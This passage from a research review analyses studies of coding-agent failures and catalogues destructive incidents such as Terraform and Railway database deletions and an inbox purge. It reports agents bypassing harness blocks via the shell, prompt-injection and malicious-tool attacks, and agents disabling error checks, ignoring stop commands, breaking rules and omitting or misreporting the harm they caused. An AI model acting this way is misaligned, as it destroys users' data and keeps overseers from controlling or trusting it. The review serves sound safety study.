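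The reports of unfollowed instructions describe two problems. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction it still had, which a more obedient model would do less often. In 28, the session became too long and the instruction dropped out of the conversation history, so a more obedient model would not have helped. This happened to the OpenClaw assistant that deleted more than 200 emails.

In the most common guardrail failure, with 77 reports, the agent runs a shell command to do what the harness blocks in its built-in tools. Another 52 reports involve filters that checked a command's wording but missed its effect. In 41 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate tasks, which led users to turn it off, or left valuable files exposed inside its boundaries.

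Harness failures contribute to more reports than model failures do, but they might not contribute to more cases of actual harm. The 290 reports include 83 flaws with no shown impact, and people can report a missing or faulty guardrail before it hurts anyone. If all 83 flaws were in the harness, harness failures would contribute to 135 of the other 207 reports, while model failures could contribute to as many as 168.

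Prompt injection's low rank among model causes is better supported. Wrong actions outnumber it by about six to one, even though the sample includes 49 demonstrated attacks. But the 21 prompt injection cases don't cover every attacker. Some attackers added arguments to commands that the harness had already approved and used them to write files or run their own code. Zhong and colleagues discuss this as a weakness of command filters.

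Al Hasan and Biswas also assigned causes, which they call contributing factors, and again allowed several for each issue:

- **Instruction prioritisation failure** (244 issues): the agent put finishing the task ahead of a limit the user had set.
- **Security criticality blindness** (141): it treated a password file or login module like any other file.
- **Agentic hallucination** (136): it acted on a false picture of the project.
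- **Tool and API misconfiguration** (134): it set up software without checking the environment.
- **Reward exploitation** (122): it removed the sign of a problem, for example by disabling the code that raised an error, and left the problem in place.
- **Contextual retrieval failure** (105): it relied on old or incomplete information about the project.

These counts are weaker evidence than the counts of failures. A user can see that an agent broke a rule, but the cause is inside the model or the harness, and public issues rarely include the records needed to find it. The leading factor also nearly restates the leading failure, since "the agent did not give priority to the instruction" adds little to "the agent broke the instruction". Some of the supporting evidence comes from agents' own accounts of their failures. One agent wrote that it had "tried to blame the user instead of admitting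 I broke it", and that explanation deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

Al Hasan and Biswas checked 15 issues to separate model failures from harness failures, and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness. That sample is too small to compare with Zhong and colleagues' figures. The selection of repositories also favours model failures, because Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six agent frameworks whose trackers consisted mostly of tool and usage problems.

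### What users post on Reddit

Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Impossible to hide secret*, studied Reddit complaints about the security and privacy of AI coding tools. They drew on about 1.1 million posts from 29 forums, published between January 2023 and March 2026. A language model selected 3,801 candidates, and two of the researchers read them all and kept 446. Of these, 297 concern security and 194 concern privacy, including 45 that concern both.

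Unauthorised file operations are the most common problem in the security posts, at 43.1%. Most of these are destructive actions, which make up 28.3% of all security posts. Operational safety, a mixed group that includes damage to live systems, is second at 23.9%. Unsafe generated code accounts for 18.2%, violations of users' constraints for 16.5% and risks from connected third-party tools for 4.7%.

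Prompt injection appears in 2.7% of the security posts, or about eight. At least one of these relays news of the Amazon Q attack rather than something that happened to the poster. A larger share, 15.5%, raises general security concerns, such as how to protect Claude Code from manipulation. Akhond and colleagues included posts that reported, questioned or warned about an identifiable problem, so their percentages measure what users discuss, which includes more than actual harm.

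Among the privacy posts, lack of transparency leads with 45.9%, and more than half of that is general worry about what the tools do with people's code. Unauthorised access to data comes second with 23.7%, mostly agents reading passwords, keys or other secrets. The most common privacy complaint is therefore uncertainty about a company's practices, which an incident catalogue would not record.

Akhond and colleagues confirmed one report themselves. A user had configured GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, not to access a file containing secrets, and complained that it ignored the restriction. When the researchers set up a similar project and asked Copilot to fix a database connection, it read the file and tried to modify it after two rounds of debugging.

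The sample may be far from complete. Akhond and colleagues checked 300 posts that the language model had rejected, found no relevant ones, and concluded that the risk of missed posts is low. But if one in a thousand rejected posts were relevant, a check of 300 would probably find none, and about 1,100 relevant posts would be missing, more than twice the number they kept. The ranking would stay the same if the missing posts resembled the ones they kept, but the check doesn't show whether they do.

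### Comparing the four studies

| Study | Source | Unit counted | Period | Top categories | Share with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | GitHub issues from 13 repositories | 547 safety failures in benign use | Up to January 2026 | Constraint violations 40.4%, destructive operations 24.5%, authorisation bypasses 18.3% | Outside the study's definition |
| Zhong and colleagues | GitHub issues (205), social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database | 290 reports of file misuse, with or without harm | February 2024 to March 2026 | Failed guardrails 51%, wrong actions 45%, rigid policies 45% | Prompt injection 7%; no total for all attacks |
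| Zhang and colleagues | Issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | 3,864 closed bugs of any kind | Closed by 12 December 2025 | Functional bugs 67.0%, usability 17.9%, compatibility 7.6% | Not given; security bugs are 1.7% |
| Akhond and colleagues | Reddit posts from 29 forums | 297 posts on security, including questions and warnings | January 2023 to March 2026 | Unauthorised file operations 43.1%, operational safety 23.9%, unsafe code 18.2% | Prompt injection 2.7%; no total for all attacks |

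Destruction of files or data is the category that matches best across sources. It accounts for 24.5% of the failures Al Hasan and Biswas studied and 28.3% of the Reddit security posts, under similar definitions. This fits Wang and colleagues' incident catalogue, where data loss is the most common harm in real-world use. Zhong and colleagues' figure of 39% for deletion is weaker evidence because they collected only reports about files, so deletion was bound to be common.

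The share of failures that involve rule-breaking depends heavily on how a study labels them. Al Hasan and Biswas find rule-breaking in 40.4% of their issues, Zhong and colleagues in 19%, and Akhond and colleagues in 16.5% of security posts. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, it is the root cause of seven of the 72 harmful incidents, or 10%. These figures could differ this much even if the agents behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues allowed one root cause per incident, while Al Hasan and Biswas could add the rule-breaking label to any other failure. Akhond and colleagues added a second label only if a post explicitly described a second problem.

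Other categories overlap because the studies could label the same event differently. Suppose a harness forbids an agent to open a file, but the agent reads it through the shell. Al Hasan and Biswas could record this as an authorisation bypass, Zhong and colleagues as a failed guardrail, Akhond and colleagues as a constraint violation, and Zhang and colleagues as a fault in file access control. Merging the four sets of labels would require rereading the original reports.

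Adding the totals would also count some events more than once. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' reports and 2,343 of Zhang and colleagues' bugs. Al Hasan and Biswas took many of their failures from Claude Code's tracker, which Wang and colleagues and Cyera also used. Agreement between these collections is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples.

The low figures for prompt injection come from only two of the four studies, and neither measures how many real victims were harmed by an attacker. Both samples end in March 2026, so they can't show how often attackers succeed against agents released since then.

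## How does an agent doing an ordinary task come to destroy data?

Usually the agent takes a step that looks sensible for its task, but an ordinary fact about the environment makes it destructive. For example, what looks like a test database is the live one, or a password left in a file opens every system the company has. Wang and colleagues describe the 62 incidents that involved no attacker in their catalogue of real harm in much the same way. Four deletions show how this happens. The accounts come mostly from the people who suffered the loss, who can be wrong about the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore recreated reported incidents, removed whatever each report blamed, and checked whether the harm stopped.

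### Deleting the wrong system

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the platform, published a postmortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, under the name alexeyondata.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform uses a state file, which lists everything it has built, to determine what to create or delete. Grigorev wanted to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

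The deletion happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list to consult, Terraform started to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the run, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. It began doing so through AWS's own command-line tool.
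4. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because that would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

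The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

The small setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) blamed for the loss explains the duplicate resources but not the deletion. With the newer state file in place, the destroy command should have removed only the duplicates. The course platform became a target only when the agent replaced that file with the older one that had been missing. The agent chose the command because Terraform had created these resources and so should remove them, which was sound reasoning for the newer file it had just replaced.

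Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform unsupervised and for trusting backups he had never fully tested. He teaches Terraform, as he mentions in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so inexperience was not the problem. He now reviews every plan, runs every destructive command himself, and keeps backups that Terraform does not control.

### Authority that nobody checked

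PocketOS lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a little over a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

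The agent needed an API token to do that, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage. Railway's API required no confirmation, so a single request erased the production volume and the backups stored with it. The newest copy PocketOS could still access was three months old.

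Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab lists several narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way through the setup screens produced the broadest kind. Crane also believed the backups were gone. According to Abdelwahab, the request had only made them look unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data.

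The lasting harm was smaller than Crane's post alone would suggest, though still considerable. Anyone who catalogued the incident from that post would have recorded a permanent loss of three months' data. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived at car-rental offices that could not see their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the offices rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

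Railway's staff knew how the company's API handled deletions before this agent used it to make one. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted 11 days earlier, on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Either a person or an agent could have sent that customer's request. Railway extended the recovery window to the API in the week of the PocketOS deletion.

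Crane's post emphasized the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence, for the same reason as the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. Agents also often leave out or deny harm they have caused. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The request itself is better evidence. It identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show whether the volume belonged to staging or production.

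If the agent did mistake one for the other, PocketOS is also a case of acting on the wrong target. The token sets it apart from DataTalks.Club. Grigorev had asked for a deletion and watched the agent announce the command, whereas nobody at PocketOS had asked the agent to delete anything.

### An instruction lost in a long session

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent started clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. She had asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her post about the incident appears in Willison (2026), an entry on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

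A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session approaches the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that her instruction was lost in the process. If so, the agent still had the task of cleaning up the inbox but could no longer see the condition she had placed on it.

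Compaction cannot explain why the agent kept issuing commands after Yue told it to stop. According to Willison's description of her screenshots, Yue asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it "Do not do that" a minute later and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The commands it issued during this exchange included one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue's messages were new, so an earlier summary could not have dropped them. The harness may have held them back until the agent had finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

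She was not sure of the cause herself. When another user blamed standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The records also differ on the outcome. Wang and colleagues report a loss of more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* describes an agent that "attempted to delete" them.

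### A command that deletes more than it names

On a Mac or Linux machine, the shell replaces a tilde at the start of a path with the location of the user's home directory before running a command. A command to delete "~" therefore deletes the user's documents, photos and settings, even though none of these appear in the command.

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders and the last is the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude, which read the log afterwards and identified the last item as the mistake. The command supports this diagnosis but does not explain why the agent added that item. Deleting the home directory was not part of the user's request, so Docker, which makes software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, is wrong to say that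 the agent did exactly what it was told.

Deleting the home directory by mistake is much easier when a folder is actually named "~". A program can create such a folder by writing to a path that starts with a tilde when the shell hasn't replaced the tilde with the home directory's path. An agent that sees the folder in a file listing and tries to delete it will delete the home directory instead, unless it puts the name in quotation marks or "./" in front of it. The tilde deletion that Zhong and colleagues recorded happened this way. In another of their reports, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

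Programmers knew before coding agents existed that a routine script could delete the wrong files. In a 2020 discussion among developers of R, a programming language for statistics, one warned that a script looping over files could erase the home directory if it met a folder named "~". In *unlink() on "~" removes the home directory*, Tomas replied with general advice to be careful when deleting files from a program. An agent writes and runs many more file-deleting commands than a person does, and often nobody reads them first.

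Reading commands before approving them might not be enough, because the approval prompt shows the command as the agent wrote it, and the dangerous part can be one or two characters long. In *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session*, the user fegome90-cmd reported losing personal documents in August 2025 and having no backup. The reply on Cursor's forum recommended running commands automatically only in an isolated environment.

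### A deletion that may not have involved an agent

In October 2026, a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, an athletic competition show, disappeared from a production server weeks before its release. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it. Nobody could restore the season, which the programme director blamed on a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again.

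TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor" rather than AI. Wang and colleagues accept that finding, which is the better choice because TV4 could question the people involved and look at the server. But "the human factor" is vague. It could mean that a person deleted the files, or that a person gave an agent permission it should not have had. In the second case, Aftonbladet's sources would be right that an agent was involved, even though TV4 was right to hold a person responsible.

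In a similar case, press reports claimed that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused an outage by deciding to delete and recreate a cloud environment. Amazon disputed this and blamed misconfigured access controls. These explanations are compatible too, since an agent can only delete what its access allows.

A postmortem like Grigorev's settles such questions by listing the commands in order and stating who approved them. Readers can disagree with his conclusion that the fault was his, and can see that the swapped state file mattered more than the new laptop. A choice between "AI" and "human" doesn't give them enough detail to judge the Swedish case in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the last tool output before the harmful action. Readers need these details to tell a careless agent from a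 badly configured one.

### Rebuilding an incident to test its cause

Wang and colleagues treat each report as a claim that a particular hazard led an agent to cause a particular harm. They build two offline copies of the environment described in the report. One contains the hazard. The other, called the matched control, is the same in every respect except that the hazard is missing. A model then attempts the same task in both, and the effect of the hazard is the difference between two harm rates:

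effect = share of runs with harm when the hazard is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

In the rebuilt Replit incident, for example, the agent has to fix a broken search during a code freeze. The project's tests use the production database, so running them to check the fix wipes 1,206 records. The models destroyed the records in about half of the runs with this shared database and in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database. This supports Lemkin's view that the shared database was a cause, though it can't show what happened inside Replit's systems in 2025.

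Coding agents build these environments, and the main risk is that they add a trap the original agent never faced. A model from another company therefore reviews each build, and Wang and colleagues reject any that adds a rule, hint or pressure missing from the original report. A deliberately reckless script must cause harm when the hazard is present and none in the control. After each run, ordinary code checks the files, database rows and sent messages for harm, so the result does not depend on the agent's own account.

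The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. When the hazard was present, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 18% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. In the control runs, which lacked the hazard, no model caused harm more than 1% of the time. The task was the same with and without the hazard in nearly all of the replications, so the hazard accounts for almost all of the harm.

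Those percentages do not estimate how often agents fail in everyday work, because every run with a hazard uses one that has already led an agent to fail. They are also averages of very uneven results. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39.

Wang and colleagues ran 15 well-known incidents many more times with GPT-5.6-luna to check that three runs per condition were not misleading. In these runs, the model had no defence against commands with hidden effects. It failed all 30 times when a clean-up script reached the home directory, and all 30 times when a deletion followed links out of the intended folder. However, it never deleted the mailbox after compaction in 30 runs, and it respected the freeze and never destroyed the Replit records in 60. The famous incidents are therefore a poor guide to what a current model will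 do.

### What "reproduced in 89%" means

Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. In the main runs, the five current models produced it in only 57 of the 108, or 53%. Of those 57, 32 passed a statistical test of the difference between the two conditions, 23 showed some harm but too little to pass, and two had no control.

The remaining 51 went through further rounds. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them with no change to the environment. For example, the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated an agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet. Another 16 were reproduced in later rounds, after builders gave the agent more turns, restored a detail of the original product or removed something that the report did not support, which brought the total reproduced to 96 of 108.

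Only the failures got these extra attempts, so the total could rise but not fall. One harmful run by one model was also enough to count. The 89% is good evidence that most of the reported mistakes are possible for some language model, but it is not the share of reports whose stated cause has been confirmed. The 32 that passed the statistical test are a better measure of that share. But among those 32, Wang and colleagues found five whose controls differed from the incident in other ways besides the hazard, and two in which a malicious mail server copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm.

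The team also concludes that current models no longer make the mistakes in incidents that only older or weaker models repeat. The data support only a weaker conclusion, because when five models run three times each and cause no harm, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Twelve replications failed to reproduce the original failure. Seven of them concern destructive actions or cloud operations, including one version of the Terraform deletion. The reports on these seven give the command that did the damage but little of the conversation that led up to it. In Grigorev's postmortem, the destroy command came after about an hour of confusion over duplicates, which shows how much the earlier conversation can matter.

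As a further check, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The overall rate of harm was almost the same, at 11 of 30 runs against 11 of 33. But the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only six of the 11 cases, which is little better than chance. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the result for any single incident.

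### What made the difference

Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. On these figures, changing the environment or the task would affect harm rates far more than switching between these models.

The 2% measures how far the models differ on average, so a model with an average record may still avoid a mistake that the others make. It also depends on which models were tested. All five were recent, and including Llama-3.1-8B would presumably have made the choice of model look more important. Claude Sonnet 5.5, added later, caused harm in 12% of runs on the 63 replications it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. It also avoided the mistake in five cases where at least four of the earlier models had made it. Better models therefore do help, although the range among the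 first five was narrow.

A single line of text in an agent's environment can change what the agent does. In a partial rebuild of the Hugging Face attack, Wang and colleagues gave each of 70 agents an isolated workspace and made the task impossible for half of them. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 agents used the board to ask for help. When the same line listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 did. In a separate version with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of the 50 agents with an impossible task posted anyway. That version also told the agents how they would be scored, which the original reports of the attack do not mention.

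To find out why agents took the harmful step, the team picked the replications in which each model failed most consistently (seven to 11 per model) and changed one element at a time.

| Change | Runs with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| User's rule restated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
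| Safe method available, but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 run in 40 to 62% |

The neutral note was as long as the note about the hazard and its consequence, so an interruption or extra text cannot explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of runs when the note gave only the fact, but in only one run in 40 when the note also stated the consequence. In the Replit example, the consequence was that the tests drop the production database.

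Restating a rule did much less, though the comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues could test this only in replications that had a rule to begin with. The result matters for Yue's mailbox, where the natural remedy is to make sure the instruction survives compaction. That would help an agent that has lost the instruction, but an agent that still has it may break it if it does not connect the rule with the step it is about to take.

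A warning of this kind is also easier to write in an experiment than in practice, because the researchers already knew the hazard. Nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete storage. The result is therefore better evidence about what caused the failures than about how well warnings would work as a general defence, though a company could still add them for hazards it has met before.

For each of 208 harmful runs, Wang and colleagues then returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again, five times with nothing changed and five times under each of several edits. In 118 runs, at least one edit cut the harm by half or more. In 94 of these, the cause was that the task had asked for the step or that the agent had never seen the hazard. In 42 other runs, the agent had seen the hazard and acted anyway, whatever the edit; 37 of those runs came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash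 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another 14 were slips that the model seldom repeated. The remaining 34 runs had no identified cause.

Agents sometimes saw evidence of a hazard without recognising the danger. A model reviewed 164 harmful transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 64 of them the hazard had appeared in a tool output before the harmful step. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164.

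### Do accidents catch models more often than attacks?

Every model that Wang and colleagues tested did harm more often in the attacker-free replications than in the prompt injection ones. They emphasise this result, but it compares accidents with only one kind of attack.

| Model | No attacker (48 replications) | Prompt injection (43) | Malicious components (13) | All attacks (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
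| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% | 37% |

When all attacks are counted, attackers caused more harm than accidents did for three of the five models (GPT-5.6-sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash). This is because of malicious components. In these replications, the user asks the agent to install or use a tool that an attacker has written or altered. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious installer in 28 of 30 repeated runs and, in 30 of 30, sent mail through a server that secretly added a recipient.

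Without the 13 component replications, the harm rates for attacks would be roughly 0% to 29%, assuming each replication had the same number of runs. Attacks would then cause harm less often than accidents for four models, and about as often for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The replications belong in the total for someone who wants to know what an agent will do in practice, because a user who installs one of the components is harmed however little the model decided. The argument for removing them is that some of the components do their damage as soon as the agent calls them, which leaves the model little to decide.

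In the prompt injection results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's margin is one percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful with about 140 runs on one side and 130 on the other. Some attacks were also at a disadvantage in the main runs. Twelve replications of published exploits against real products caused harm in only two of 180 runs. The planted text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 runs with logs, so the attack could not have worked in the other 58. Other attacks depended on a feature that the rebuilt product lacked. For example, four of the original exploits worked because the product displayed an image in the agent's reply, which sent data to the attacker without a click.

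Of the 12 exploits, eight ran again in later rounds. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, reproduced five of them, and the five main models each reproduced between zero and four. So the main runs understate the danger from prompt injection, but the newer models still resisted at least half of these attacks. Most of the models tested have become fairly good at refusing instructions planted in a web page or an email. They have made less progress with hazards that contain no suspicious instruction, such as one that an attacker built into a tool or a colleague left in a configuration file.

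### The same hazards in Codex and Claude Code

All of those runs used a simple harness that Wang and colleagues wrote. A commercial harness has its own system prompt, tools and safety rules, which might prevent some of the harm. The team therefore ran ten of the destructive-action replications in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran unattended, with approval prompts switched off.

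Each product caused harm in three of its 30 runs, all of them based on the same incident. In the original report, Anthropic's Cowork agent was reorganising documents on a Mac that had moved their contents to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and left empty placeholders behind. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals, destroying the documents. In the rebuilt version, the placeholders passed the check that the user had asked for, and both products lost the files in every run with the hazard and in none of the control runs.

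The products caused no harm in the other nine incidents, which included the Replit deletion and a `terraform destroy` with an old state file. In the Replit case, both products asked for permission because of the code freeze. The low rate of harm mostly reflects which incidents the team picked, rather than the commercial harnesses. In the researchers' own harness, one of the same two models caused harm in three of 30 runs on these ten incidents, and the other in four. The team also ran each incident only three times per product, and an agent that makes a given mistake one time in three would avoid it in all three runs about 30% of the time.

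## Can counts of reports be read as frequencies?

Counts of reports can be read as frequencies only within narrow limits. A count depends on how often a failure happens and on how often someone notices it and makes it public, and those chances differ greatly between kinds of failure. The replications by Wang and colleagues avoid this problem because the researchers know how many runs they started, although their rates apply only to the hazards they built in. The incident catalogues and bug trackers have no count of runs in everyday use.

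### From failures to reports

For any one kind of failure, the expected number of reports is a product of four quantities:

reports = runs × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that a noticed failure becomes public

The first two give the number of failures, and the other two determine how many of them other people hear about. The figures below are invented.

| | Runs | Failure rate | Failures | Noticed | Made public if noticed | Reports |
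|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| Attacks | 100,000 | 0.02% | 20 | 100% | 90% | 18 |

If there were 200 accidents and 20 attacks, and 5% of the accidents and 90% of the attacks were reported, a catalogue would list 10 accidents and 18 attacks. Even if every report were accurate and correctly labelled, attacks would wrongly appear more common than accidents.

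The ratio of reports for two kinds of failure equals the ratio of their true numbers multiplied by the ratio of their chances of being reported. In the example, accidents outnumber attacks 10 to 1, but an accident is only one eighteenth as likely to be reported, so there are 10 reports of accidents for every 18 of attacks. The rarer kind of failure gets more reports whenever its advantage in being reported is larger than the other's advantage in frequency.

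The same arithmetic shows how large a reporting gap would overturn an actual finding. Wang and colleagues count 62 harmful incidents without an attacker and 10 with one. Harmful attacks and accidents would be equally common if an attack were about a sixth as likely as an accident to reach the catalogue. The two leading root causes, with 23 and 21 incidents, would be equally common if incidents with the first cause were only 10% more likely to be catalogued than incidents with the second.

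Demonstrated attacks do not fit the formula. Researchers who attack a product can keep trying until something works, so the number of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking, which products they choose and how easily those products fail. It hardly depends on how many people use the products.

### Which way the distortions push

Researchers publish attacks because a new exploit earns them credit. This raises the count of attacks, and a few prolific people can raise it a lot. Of the 336 records in the Agent Incident Registry in which a generative agent acted, 75 have Embrace the Red, an independent research site, as their first source. None of those 75 involves realised harm, so they inflate the count of attacks but not the count of harmful ones.

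Companies that suffer accidents have the opposite incentive. If an agent deletes a company's database and the company restores it from a backup, it gains little by announcing the incident. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that public GitHub repositories probably under-represent business use and incidents that companies resolved internally. This underreporting lowers the count of accidents, perhaps most at companies whose engineers can repair the damage themselves.

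Reports undercount attacks because victims can miss a theft. People notice a missing database, but copying a password leaves the original in place. Victims can't report harm they never notice, so the share of users who never notice it is probably higher than the 8% in Zhong and colleagues' reports. If victims in the example noticed only a tenth of the attacks, the 20 attacks would produce about two reports instead of 18.

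Some accidents are nearly as hard to see, because agents often don't mention the harm in their final message. A user who reads only that message wouldn't know to report the accident until they needed the missing data.

Dramatic deletions attract the press, which raises their count relative to silent theft and minor accidents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably over-represents incidents that people write about. Only 29 of their 199 incidents rely on news alone, but news stories may also have led the searchers to some of the others. Al Hasan and Biswas note that bug trackers have a similar bias towards visible, severe failures.

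Popular products with public issue trackers get more reports than others. Al Hasan and Biswas applied the same filter to all 13 repositories, and they attribute the concentration of failures in tools such as Claude Code to the tools' popularity and busy trackers. The concentration is therefore not evidence that Claude Code is less safe than a product whose users report problems privately. The counts also overrepresent the typical failures of coding agents, such as deleted files, relative to those of office assistants and browser agents.

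Records can also differ greatly in how much harm they cover. Kumar and colleagues count 11,908 exposed credentials that still worked as one record, and more than 30,000 downloads as another. Counting records therefore understates failures that spread, such as malicious packages, compared with accidents that hit one user at a time.

On balance, counts of reports clearly overstate how common demonstrated attacks are. Among harmful incidents, they could overstate or understate the share caused by attacks rather than accidents, because some accidents are fixed privately and some thefts go unnoticed.

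### Removing the largest publishers from the Registry

To test how much their results depend on who publishes, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share of records with realised harm for different selections of records.

| Records included | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative agent acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
| The same, high-confidence records only | 314 | 70 | 22% |
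| The same, without the largest source | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| The same, without the ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |
| Full catalogue | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Dropping any one of the ten largest sources left the share of records involving harm between 23% and 31%. Dropping all ten raised it to 40%, because together they supplied half of the 336 records but only 14 of the 81 cases of harm. This shows how much the result depends on what those ten sources publish. The 40% is not a corrected figure, since the remaining sources are no more representative of agent use than the ones removed.

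A standard 95% interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. Kumar and colleagues also resampled whole publishers at a time, which kept records from the same source together, and the interval widened to between 15% and 38%. Even the wider interval describes only variation within the Registry and doesn't give a range for the share of all agent failures that cause harm.

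A pattern in the reports can easily be mistaken for a pattern in the agents. In the Registry, realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, 8% of those about agents that need approval, 24% of those about semi-autonomous agents and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. These are shares of reports, so they don't show by themselves that autonomy makes agents several times more dangerous.

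Most of the pattern disappears without the demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures. Only 7 of the 83 records about assistants concern real-world accidents or attacks, compared with 33 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. Among these real-world cases, harm occurred in 6 of 7 for assistants, 2 of 2 for agents that need approval, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous agents and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may well increase the risk, but these records aren't enough to show that it does.

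Kumar and colleagues state that none of their counts estimates incidence, prevalence, the risk of a particular vendor's products or how well safeguards work. People seldom report safeguards that worked, and the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't mention how safeguards performed. The search was in English, so it probably missed events elsewhere.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events a search missed from its overlap with a second search. If one search finds 100 events, a second finds 80, and 40 appear in both, then the first search caught half of what the second found, which suggests about 200 events in total. The method needs independent searches, so it can't be reliably applied to the Registry's 115 duplicate candidates. Every channel picks up the same famous incidents and misses the obscure ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.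 Kumar and colleagues therefore decline to estimate from duplicates how many events they missed. The method also can't count failures that nobody disclosed, because they don't appear in any public source.

Al Hasan and Biswas also decline to estimate failure rates from the issues they studied. They add that their filter favored precision over completeness, so failures with little documentation were more likely to be left out.

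### How aviation gets its rates

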